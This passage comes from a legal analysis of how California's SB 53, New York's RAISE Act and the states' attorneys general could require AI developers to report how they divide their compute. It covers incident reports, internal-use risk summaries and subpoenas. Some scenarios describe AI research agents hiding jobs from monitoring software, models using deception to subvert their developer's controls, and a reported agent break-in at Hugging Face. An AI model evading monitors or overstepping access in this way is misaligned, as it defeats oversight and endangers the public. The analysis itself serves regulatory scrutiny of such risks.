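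The enacted text of *Senate Bill No. 53* (LegiScan, 2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

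A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour

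Many serious events fall outside this list. Public accounts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face mention no injuries and no damage on the scale of $1 billion. OpenAI would then have had to report it to California only if the agent had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

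None of these items requires a compute figure. Suppose one of the invented developer's research agents hides its jobs from the monitoring software and runs them on 1,000 chips for a week, using 168,000 chip-hours. An engineer describing the incident would probably mention that figure, but the company could omit it and still complete every part of the report. The company may file an amended report if it learns more, but it does not have to.

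### Summaries of internal-use risk

Large frontier developers, meaning those above the law's revenue threshold, must also send the Office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. They must do this every three months unless they specify "another reasonable schedule" and inform the Office in writing. The Office cannot veto the schedule a developer chooses. Officials could argue that reporting once a year was unreasonable, but only the attorney general could take the developer to court.

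The word "any" may leave a further gap, because a company that made no assessment in a given quarter arguably has nothing to summarise. But it can't avoid assessments altogether, because each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. How often a developer has something to report may therefore depend on what it committed to in its framework.

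This summary is the filing most likely to mention compute, because computing capacity affects the risk that the developer has to assess. An agent that evades control can do more with 2,000 chips than with 20, and thousands of agents are harder to supervise than ten. The invented developer's research agents used 5 million chip-hours between July and September, equivalent to about 2,260 chips running day and night. A careful assessment would cover how many agents there were, how many chips they could use and who checked their work, and a useful summary would include those details.

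But SB 53 does not list what the summary must contain. Its rules for developers mention computing power only in the definitions, to determine which models and companies the law covers. A developer does not have to report the training compute that brings it under the law, whereas the AI Act requires providers to document that figure for each model.

The term "internal use" also excludes most of the compute split. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as arising from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", but the duty to send summaries mentions only internal use. Serving customers is deployment, and a large training run is development, at least until someone in the company starts using the resulting model. Many capability experiments use small models far below the 10^26 threshold.

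The law does not define internal use, so some cases are uncertain. If a developer's released model writes training data for its successor, or grades the successor's answers, the developer is arguably using a frontier model internally. It would have a reason to discuss that work in its risk assessment, but it still would not have to say what share of its chips the work used.

### Whether California's Office can ask for more

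The Office must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the Office must review the internal-use summaries, but it must protect them and limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

SB 53 also does not let the Office demand figures missing from a summary, obtain the documents behind it, interview employees or inspect a data centre. An official can ask a company how many chips its research agents use, but the company can decline to answer without penalty under the law.

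Supporters of a broader power could cite a clause in SB 53 that requires courts to construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. The clause could matter if a company filed a single sentence as its summary, but it would be a weak basis for an inspection power that is not in the Act.

The Office can make rules only to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. Developers may then follow those instead. The Office cannot use this power to set the contents of the internal-use summary, because a different section of the law requires that summary.

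SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer includes a compute figure, it would therefore be taking a legal risk by writing that its agents had used 1 million chip-hours when its logs showed 5 million.

From 2027, the Office must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Johnson (2025) notes in CalMatters that the report will be anonymised, so the public won't learn which models were involved. The law does not require the report to cover the internal-use summaries, so even if some of the 2026 summaries contained compute figures, it might never mention them.

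### New York's oversight office

The amended RAISE Act creates a regulator but does not name it. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* refers only to an office that reports to the superintendent of the Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

The state has given this role to its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. In September, Governor Kathy Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that he was DIGIT's first full-time hire and worked alongside the department's existing staff. Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the state budget provides $10.4 million to implement the act, but the state had not said how many people the office would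 eventually employ. Large frontier developers must also pay a share of the office's costs.

From January 2027, DIGIT will receive the same two kinds of report as California's Office, but on stricter terms. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Because this deadline is shorter than California's, DIGIT will hear about incidents sooner, but engineers will have less time to work out from the scheduler logs how much compute a model used.

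New York gives the regulator more control over when developers file internal-use summaries. A developer can depart from the quarterly schedule only if DIGIT agrees. Current guidance from the Department of Financial Services requires companies to file within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If the first summaries cover January to March 2027, they will be due by 30 April.

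DIGIT may also pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. SB 53 allows California's Office to pass on incident reports, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. A surprising compute figure in a summary could therefore reach state enforcers more easily in New York than in California.

The published safety frameworks cover the same ten subjects in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the requirements as identical. New York's wording differs slightly in that it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A detailed description of internal governance might explain who decides how much compute the safety teams get, but it doesn't have to give the amount.

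### How DIGIT's role differs from the attorney general's

DIGIT receives the filings, makes rules and maintains the register of large developers. It can impose penalties for certain registration failures after giving notice and holding a hearing. For most other violations, such as a missing summary or a misleading statement, the attorney general has to sue. The law firm Davis Polk also describes enforcement as divided between the office and the attorney general. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

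The RAISE Act does not expressly let DIGIT demand a company's internal records. The Department of Financial Services examines the books of the banks and insurers it supervises, but the act grants no comparable power over AI developers.

The closest provision requires each large developer to name a person who is "responsible for receiving inquiries" about the act from DIGIT and other government bodies. Lawmakers evidently expected officials to ask questions. But a duty to receive an inquiry is weaker than a duty to answer it, and the act sets no deadline for replying and no specific penalty for failing to reply. A developer might still choose to answer, since DIGIT can respond to a poor answer by making a rule or talking to the attorney general.

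New York has also set up a testing centre at Binghamton University, which will work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, but they can study only what companies disclose publicly. The centre may help DIGIT judge whether a company's safety claims are plausible, though it will not give the state access to scheduler logs or unreleased models.

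### Registration since November 2026

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Registration becomes compulsory on 1 January 2027, when the section of the law that requires it takes effect, but companies can register before then. An earlier Infobae article, *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), misleadingly described registration as compulsory from November.

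Reports of the launch name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, but do not mention whether either has. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, though a spokesperson declined to explain how. Once the law takes effect, DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, and the list should show which companies are missing.

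To register, a company files a disclosure statement. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, requires the statement to include the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its significant owners and three contacts, but no information about its compute.

### Whether a New York rule could require compute data

The same section requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office". Read alone, these words would let DIGIT ask about compute on the registration form, but the items the section specifically lists only cover who the company is and how to reach it. A company must also renew the statement whenever the information in it changes materially. Anthropic's accounts show that a compute split can change within months, so a company that had to include one might have to refile several times a year. A court would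 probably conclude that the statement is meant for more stable facts.

DIGIT's general rulemaking power is a better basis. Under New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the act, and it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency. The section gives three examples:

- information about what happened after a critical safety incident
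- sharing plans and protocols
- sending safety frameworks to DIGIT

The word "consider" is better read as letting DIGIT adopt new requirements itself. The sentence containing it is in a section on rulemaking, directly after the words that authorise rules, and an office doesn't need a law's permission to study an idea. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad. A developer could argue that "consider" does not mean "impose", and that DIGIT may only study new requirements and recommend them to lawmakers in the annual report it must produce from 2028, which has to include any recommended changes to the act.

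The developer would have a stronger argument about the subject of the rule. All three examples concern incidents or safety documents, not how a company runs its business. The list is not exhaustive, but courts often interpret general words in light of the examples beside them. The developer could add that Hochul asked for the 2026 amendments because the original bill, in her words, "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". A rule requiring every company to report all its compute might look like a return to that approach.

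DIGIT could answer that the same amendments contain the rulemaking clause, and that a rule naming five categories and one unit would be specific. It could also cite the act's statement of purpose, which says that safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks. The amount of compute a company gives to AI research agents is evidence of that scale.

New York's test is in one respect easier to meet than the necessity requirement in Article 91 of the AI Act. DIGIT would only have to show that a reporting requirement facilitates safety and transparency in line with the New York law's purpose. Requiring a compute figure could do that even if no particular duty depended on the figure.

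The act's scope is a firmer limit. It applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model trained in another state is covered if New Yorkers can use it, but an experiment on a small model is not, wherever it takes place. Applied to the invented developer's compute, the case for a rule varies:

- **AI research agents (5%).** This is the strongest case if the agents run on a frontier model. DIGIT could present the rule as specifying the contents of a summary that companies already have to file.
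- **Large training runs (20%).** DIGIT needs training compute to check which models exceed 10^26 operations. National Law Review already advises companies to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions. But coverage depends on the total for each model, which is different from the share of a quarter's compute.
- **Safety work (3%).** Developers must describe how they review the adequacy of their safety measures, and compute is some evidence of adequacy. Basic research on small models would be harder to include.
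- **Capability experiments (27%).** If a third of them start from a copy of a frontier model, a rule could arguably cover 9% of the company's compute. The other 18% would fall outside the act.
- **Serving customers (45%).** This is deployment, so it is within the act's scope if the models are frontier models available in New York. Its connection with catastrophic risk is weak, and DIGIT would probably have to justify the figure as context for the others.

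DIGIT could try to find the missing 18% by asking for the company's total compute and subtracting the reported categories. The company would object that the total includes work outside the act. DIGIT could reply that officials can learn little about priorities from an amount of compute unless they know the total. The act's text does not settle this, and a cautious office might begin with the research agents alone.

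With a rule, DIGIT could require every large developer to use the same categories and unit, which would make their figures much easier to compare than answers to separate letters. But a rule is poorly suited to following up an odd answer from one company. A rule also takes time to make, since New York agencies normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments. Reports on DIGIT's first months do not mention a proposal on compute. The extensions Hochul has discussed include emergency shut-off mechanisms for AI models, according to Infobae.

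### What the invented developer would file

In California, the most informative filing would be an internal-use summary in which the developer gave the figures it had used in its own assessment. It might read as follows:

> This summarizes our assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use between July and September 2026. AI research agents running on our released model wrote code and started experiments. They used about 5 million chip-hours, or about 2,260 chips running continuously. We assessed whether the agents could evade our control or carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. They could start jobs without approval but could not change the software that monitors them. That software used 200,000 chip-hours. We consider the remaining risk low.

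California could not insist on all of this. If the assessment's conclusion depended on the agents' capacity, a summary that left this out might be misleading, which gives the state some leverage. But the developer could reply that every summary omits something. Even this generous version does not include the total of 100 million chip-hours, so the state could not use it to calculate a share of compute.

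New York could require the same summary from 2027, and nothing more about compute unless DIGIT makes a rule. Suppose that it adopts an ambitious one, that the rule survives a challenge in court, and that the developer divides its compute in the same way in a later quarter. The company could then have to attach a statement like this:

> We used 100 million chip-hours this quarter. Of these, 45 million went to serving frontier models to customers, 20 million to large training runs for frontier models, and 9 million to capability experiments that started from a frontier model. Another 3 million went to work we label as safety, 5 million to AI research agents, and 18 million to all other work.

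The table shows which of the five numbers each filing would contain.

| Share of compute | California, or New York without a new rule | New York with an ambitious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 45% serving customers | No | Yes |
| 20% large training runs | No | Yes |
| 27% capability experiments | No | 9% directly, and the other 18% within "all other work" |
| 3% labelled as safety | At most the chip-hours used to monitor the agents | Yes, using the company's own label |
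| 5% AI research agents | Chip-hours but no share, if the company includes them | Yes |

The statement under the ambitious rule would give DIGIT almost the whole split, but not the underlying records. If the company classified some of its agents' capability research as safety work, the figures would still add up to 100 million. DIGIT could ask the company's contact to explain the categories, but the RAISE Act gives it no express power to demand the scheduler logs and project tags that would show the mistake.

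## How the attorneys general could demand compute records

California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's DIGIT depend largely on what developers send them. The two states' attorneys general can order a company to hand over internal records before filing a lawsuit, and both used this power on OpenAI in 2026. They still need a legal ground for asking about compute, and the most promising one is often a public statement the company has made about its resources.

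### What the attorneys general enforce under the AI laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalise the same conduct. A large frontier developer is liable if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits
- fails to comply with its own safety framework

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025). New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that sent three misleading quarterly summaries would therefore risk up to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. Those sums are small for a company of Anthropic's size, so the penalties matter for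 compute records mainly because each possible violation gives the attorney general something to investigate.

If a developer failed to file an incident report, the attorneys general could justify only a narrow request for compute records. For example, if an AI research agent hid its jobs from the monitoring software, the developer's duty to report this would depend partly on how many chips the agent controlled. The scheduler logs for those jobs would therefore be relevant, but the logs of unrelated capability experiments would not be.

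The ban on misleading statements is broader, since it covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk and, for a large developer, whether it follows its framework. New York's act, like California's, exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Neither act has a similar exemption for a developer that breaks its own framework. If the framework promised safety teams a certain amount of compute, the developer would breach it by giving them less, even if it had meant to keep the promise. The developer could lower the promise first, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

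### Consumer-protection and securities laws

Both acts leave the states' other laws in force. California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large because courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for how it marketed pelvic mesh implants.

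New York's attorney general could use Executive Law section 63(12), which covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business and counts false promises as fraud. Another option is General Business Law section 349, which prohibits practices that deceive consumers. Amendments signed in March 2026 also let the attorney general sue over unfair and abusive practices. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* (2026) describes how the amendments keep the case law that requires the conduct to be aimed at consumers. A research blog post about compute may have too little to do with what consumers buy to meet that requirement.

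The Martin Act, New York's securities law, covers misleading statements to investors. The attorney general does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that an investor relied on the statement. If a developer sold shares in New York and misstated its compute split in the offering document, the Martin Act would be the most obvious law to use.

California has already used its general laws against an AI developer. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging a public nuisance and "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Press accounts do not mention a claim under SB 53, whose narrow definition of a critical safety incident may not cover the break-in.

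Bonta blames the attack on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The compute split would be relevant evidence for that, although a small share for safety would prove little by itself. The lawsuit also gives California another way to request these figures, because each side can demand documents from the other under the court's discovery rules, which generally cover anything relevant to the dispute.

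California may also have grounds to demand compute records from OpenAI that it lacks for most developers. According to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta's office signed a binding agreement that included safety and security commitments when it cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. Because a nonprofit foundation still controls OpenAI and California's attorney general supervises charities, his office could also ask whether the company's use of resources is consistent with the foundation's purposes.

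### How a statement about compute makes records relevant

Suppose the invented developer's safety framework promises that safety work will receive "at least 10% of our research compute". Between July and September 2026, the developer used 55 million of its 100 million chip-hours for large training runs, capability experiments, work labelled as safety and AI research agents. If all 55 million count as research compute, the 3 million labelled as safety come to 5.5%. But if half of the agents' 5 million chip-hours went to safety research, the safety total rises to 5.5 million, or exactly 10%.

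Checking whether the company had kept its promise would require classifying the agents' jobs and verifying the total compute. Because the company promised a percentage of that total, the attorney general would have good reason to ask about capability experiments as well as safety work. Under the AI Act, the argument from adequacy covers those experiments only indirectly.

The records that become relevant depend on what the company has stated:

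| Statement | Records that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| "Safety is our highest priority" | Possibly the whole split, but a court may find the claim too vague to be false |
| "Our safety teams have the compute they need" | The amounts that the teams requested, received and used |
| "Safety gets at least 10% of our research compute" | Logs and tags for all research and training, but not for serving customers |
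| "Safety gets at least 10% of all our compute" | The same logs and tags, plus the total for serving customers |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" so that it could intervene faster when its models misbehave, the Los Angeles Times reports. SB 53 already applied by then. The statement gives no amount and may refer to staff or money rather than compute, but California could ask how much the company put into this work before and after the attack, including compute. It would be hard to extend that question to the compute that serves customers.

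Anthropic's 6% estimate for safety work in July 2026 is much easier to test. The argument's main drawback is that a company can avoid it by publishing nothing. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this problem, because a developer that explains its categories and keeps its calculation faces little risk from an honest mistake, although it may still have to show its records.

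### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023, when it announced a team for superalignment, meaning research on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work over the next four years. In May 2024, the month OpenAI dissolved the team, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. His sources, people familiar with the team, said that its allocation never came close to 20% and that OpenAI had set no clear method for calculating the figure.

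In August 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This version of the commitment covers more kinds of work than the original, and the 20% is no longer a share of only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

The change of base makes a large difference. Suppose the invented developer had made the original pledge in July 2023, when it had secured 50 million chip-hours. It would have to give safety work 10 million chip-hours over four years, or 2.5 million a year. It used 3 million for safety in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so it could keep the original pledge while giving safety only 3% of its compute. Altman's version, read as applying to each quarter, would require 20 million chip-hours, 17 million more than the developer used for safety.

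The 2023 pledge can't itself violate SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law applied when OpenAI made it. New laws normally apply only to later conduct, and nothing in either act suggests otherwise. If OpenAI repeated the pledge today, or claimed to have kept it, California could treat that as a new statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. New York could do the same from January 2027.

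The older laws are more useful. California's unfair competition law generally allows four years to bring a claim, and New York's Executive Law section 63(12) allows six. Counted from the announcement, those limits give California until July 2027 and New York until July 2029. The three-year limit that normally applies to section 349 has already passed for the 2023 pledge, but not for Altman's 2024 statement.

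Even so, a broken promise is not necessarily fraud. The state's case would be much stronger if OpenAI had never intended to provide the compute, and budget papers from mid-2023 would be the best evidence of that. OpenAI could also reply that the four years run until July 2027, so a shortage in the first year did not break the pledge. An attorney general would still have reasonable grounds to request records of what compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, what it planned to give the team, and what the team used. Those records would not show how OpenAI divides its compute now. To get recent records, the state would do better to rely on Altman's version or on a later company statement.

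### Promises in current documents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly described dangerous capabilities, tests and safeguards in the safety frameworks they published in 2025. They did not promise safety work a fixed share of compute. Neither state's law requires such a promise, and a company that wants to stay free to reassign its chips has an obvious reason not to make one. Developers revise these frameworks often, so an official would need to check the version in force during the period under investigation.

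Tom's Hardware's and Rijo's accounts of Anthropic's stock market filing do not mention a promise to devote a share of compute to safety. But if a company told investors how much compute it had used for research, New York could use the Martin Act to check the figure, and the records might show how the research compute was divided.

### California's investigative subpoena

Sections 11180 and following of California's Government Code let the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction and possible violations of the law. As head of the state's Department of Justice, the attorney general can order a company to produce documents, make witnesses testify and put written questions to the company. Written questions are particularly useful for compute because a developer may have logs and tags but no finished table showing how it divides its computing power.

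In the leading case, *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that a department may demand evidence without first bringing charges. Like a grand jury, the department can investigate on mere suspicion, or simply to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. It must have authority to make the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

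California therefore doesn't need evidence that a developer has misled anyone. The attorney general could demand compute records to check whether a developer follows its safety framework, provided the records could help test something in the framework. A demand made only to learn how AI companies use their chips would probably fail, because it wouldn't connect the records to any law the attorney general enforces.

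California Attorney General Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. The inquiry covers incidents during testing and development as well as after release, so California does not face the dispute over unreleased models that complicates the AI Act. The statement doesn't mention compute. *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (Tom's Hardware) points out that a subpoena does not mean investigators have found a violation.

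### New York's powers and relevance test

Executive Law section 63(12), General Business Law section 349 and the Martin Act each let New York's attorney general issue subpoenas. The Martin Act also lets her require a written statement, under oath if she chooses, about the facts she is investigating. She could use that power in a securities investigation to obtain a new calculation.

New York's highest court set out the general test in *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988). The attorney general must have authority for the investigation and some factual basis for it, and the material she demands must be reasonably related to the subject of the investigation. Courts presume that she is acting in good faith. They will quash a subpoena only if the material is utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry or the search will obviously find nothing legitimate.

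In principle, this requires slightly more than *Brovelli*, since New York's attorney general needs some basis for starting an investigation. The difference is unlikely to matter much, because a former employee's account, a credible press report or a mismatch between a company's public statement and its filing with DIGIT could supply that basis. The Martin Act is even looser, because it allows the attorney general to investigate whenever they believe it is in the public interest.

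New York subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 on behalf of a coalition of 42 attorneys general. Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, lists the subjects the Wall Street Journal found in the subpoena, including advertising, user engagement, health data, minors, "deep learning models" and company policies. The list does not include how OpenAI divides its computing power, and most of it concerns how the company treats its users. The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI* quotes the company as saying it intended to "engage constructively" with the states.

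### How companies resist, and who else has the records

If a company refuses to comply with a California subpoena, the attorney general must ask a superior court to enforce it, and the company faces contempt only if it disobeys the court. In New York, a company that objects normally asks the attorney general to withdraw or narrow the subpoena, then asks a court to quash it. Ignoring a Martin Act subpoena is riskier, because refusing to comply without reasonable cause is a crime.

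Most disputes are about how much a company must produce. A developer could offer quarterly totals instead of logs, or produce records for safety teams but withhold those for capability research. It might also have its lawyers supervise how jobs are classified and claim that the analysis is confidential. That could protect the legal advice, but the scheduler logs would still be ordinary business records.

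A subpoena may produce little at first. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to California's with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to a CyberScoop report quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

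The attorneys general can also subpoena third parties. A cloud host could confirm how much capacity a developer rented, and a chip supplier or an auditor might have records of other parts of the total. These records would help to check the developer's total, but would seldom show how the developer divided it. The developer could object that the federal Stored Communications Act restricts what a host may disclose about its customers, especially the contents of their stored files. The attorneys general can avoid that problem by asking the developer for its own logs.

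### The Exxon case

New York's investigation of the oil company Exxon Mobil is the closest precedent for comparing a company's internal figures with its public statements. It began in November 2015, when the attorney general subpoenaed Exxon about its statements on climate change. The state eventually focused on the "proxy cost" of carbon, an assumed price that Exxon told investors it used to account for future climate rules.

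The state obtained Exxon's internal planning figures and compared them with what the company had told the public. It alleged that Exxon publicly assumed emissions in developed countries would cost $60 a ton in 2030, while its internal guidance until 2014 used $40, and that some project plans used lower costs or none. Investors who believed the public figures might have thought Exxon was better prepared for climate rules than it was.

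New York also sought documents from Exxon's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. Exxon objected that Texas law protected its communications with accountants. A New York court applied its own state's law, which has no such privilege, and ordered the auditor to comply. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2017. Attorneys general could likewise seek records from the accountants who check a developer's compute spending.

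Exxon produced millions of pages, and the state sued in 2018, bringing claims under the Martin Act and section 63(12), among others. The state lost after a trial in 2019. Justice Barry Ostrager found that it had not proved any material misstatement, even though the Martin Act did not require it to prove intent. Exxon's public proxy cost and the costs it applied to particular projects were different measures used for different purposes. The judge did not believe that the difference would have misled a reasonable investor, and the state had called no investor who claimed to have been misled.

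A gap between a developer's public and internal figures does not by itself prove deception. Suppose a developer publicly reports that 10% of its research spending goes to safety, and the attorney general finds an internal table that gives 5.5%. The public figure may include salaries while the table covers only chip-hours, or the two may rest on different definitions of safety. To allege deception, the attorney general would have to obtain the definitions as well as the numbers, and show that the difference mattered to the people who heard the statement.

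But New York lost at trial, after it had obtained the records. The standard for a subpoena is much lower than the standard for liability, because an investigation is meant to find out whether there is a case. A regulator that wants to learn how a company divides its compute may therefore succeed even if the company has done nothing wrong.

### A subpoena to the invented developer

If the invented developer's framework contained the 10% promise, California could send it the following demand:

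> This subpoena concerns possible violations of sections 17200 and 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code. In your safety framework, you promised to give safety work at least 10% of your research compute. For 1 July to 30 September 2026, please produce the documents you used to check whether you had kept this promise, records sufficient to show the chip-hours used by each training, research and safety project, and any board presentation about dividing compute. Please explain in writing what you count as research compute and as safety work, and how you classified jobs started by AI research agents. You may use a sample to classify those jobs if you describe your method.

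This demand would probably satisfy *Brovelli* because it names laws that the attorney general enforces and ties every item to the promise. The phrase "records sufficient to show" lets the company choose a manageable set of records that proves the amounts instead of handing over every log. The answer should cover 55% of the company's compute and might reveal the rest, because a board presentation is likely to include the total.

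If the framework contained only general language about taking safety seriously, the attorney general would need another basis for demanding compute records. One possible basis is the requirement that the framework describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate. That requirement could justify asking for records of such a review and of the compute given to particular safeguards. It would be a much weaker basis for demanding a list of every research project.

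### Fishing expeditions and compelled speech

A developer would probably call a broad demand a fishing expedition. The US Supreme Court weakened this objection in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), on which *Brovelli* relies, by holding that an agency may check whether a company is obeying the law even if the agency has little more than curiosity to go on. The Court added that a demand could exceed the agency's power if it were too sweeping and too unrelated to the inquiry. The attorneys general could avoid that criticism by requesting records about a particular promise in a particular quarter, rather than every compute record since 2023.

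The company might also argue that the state is forcing it to speak. Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court for California partly support this argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about reports on whether online services might expose children to harmful material.

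Those laws required companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. The number of chip-hours a project used is a business fact, and a demand for an existing log does not make the company express a view about it. The objection is stronger if the state imposes its own definition of safety and makes the company sort its work by that definition. The state could largely avoid this problem by asking about named activities instead. A subpoena also does not, by itself, require the company to publish anything.

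### Retaliation claims in federal court

A company can claim that an attorney general is punishing it for its opinions. Such claims became easier to bring in federal court on 29 April 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (previously *First Choice v. Platkin*). New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women. All nine justices agreed that the demand had already injured the group's First Amendment right of association. The group could therefore challenge it in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce the subpoena, as Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) explains.

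King & Spalding's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) says the ruling could also be a powerful tool for companies, especially where a demand burdens speech or another federal right. But the Court decided only that the group could bring its case. It sent the rest back to the lower courts, according to Supreme Court Case Tracker's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc., Petitioner v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

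Compute records also differ from donor lists. People may stop supporting a cause if the state can learn their names, but disclosing chip-hours seems unlikely to have a similar effect. Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2026), in *Supreme Court Unanimously Limits State AG's Subpoena Power Over Donor Information*, connect the ruling mainly with charities, advocacy organisations and other groups engaged in protected speech. An AI developer would more likely have to show retaliation, for example that an attorney general targeted it for campaigning against his preferred AI law.

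Such claims sometimes succeed. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a Texas demand for records from Media Matters, a media watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Exxon argued similarly against the climate investigations, but a federal judge in New York dismissed its suit in 2018, finding the company's evidence of bad faith too speculative. OpenAI complains that California's lawsuit "appears to single out" the company, but being singled out isn't the same as being punished for speech. An attorney general would strengthen his position by sending the same compute questions to several developers.

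### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later that year President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The Federal Communications Commission also asked whether it could use its powers to override them. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

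An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency would have to issue a valid rule under authority from Congress. In November 2026, New York still opened registration under the RAISE Act, and California still sued OpenAI. Press accounts of these events don't mention a federal law that displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

If Congress did displace state AI laws, the states' consumer-protection and securities laws might survive, because they apply to every kind of business and federal bills often exempt such laws. The attorneys general would lose the power to penalise a developer for breaking its safety framework, but they could still investigate whether its statements about compute had deceived customers or investors. A broad enough federal law could prevent even that.

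### The Federal Trade Commission's reporting power

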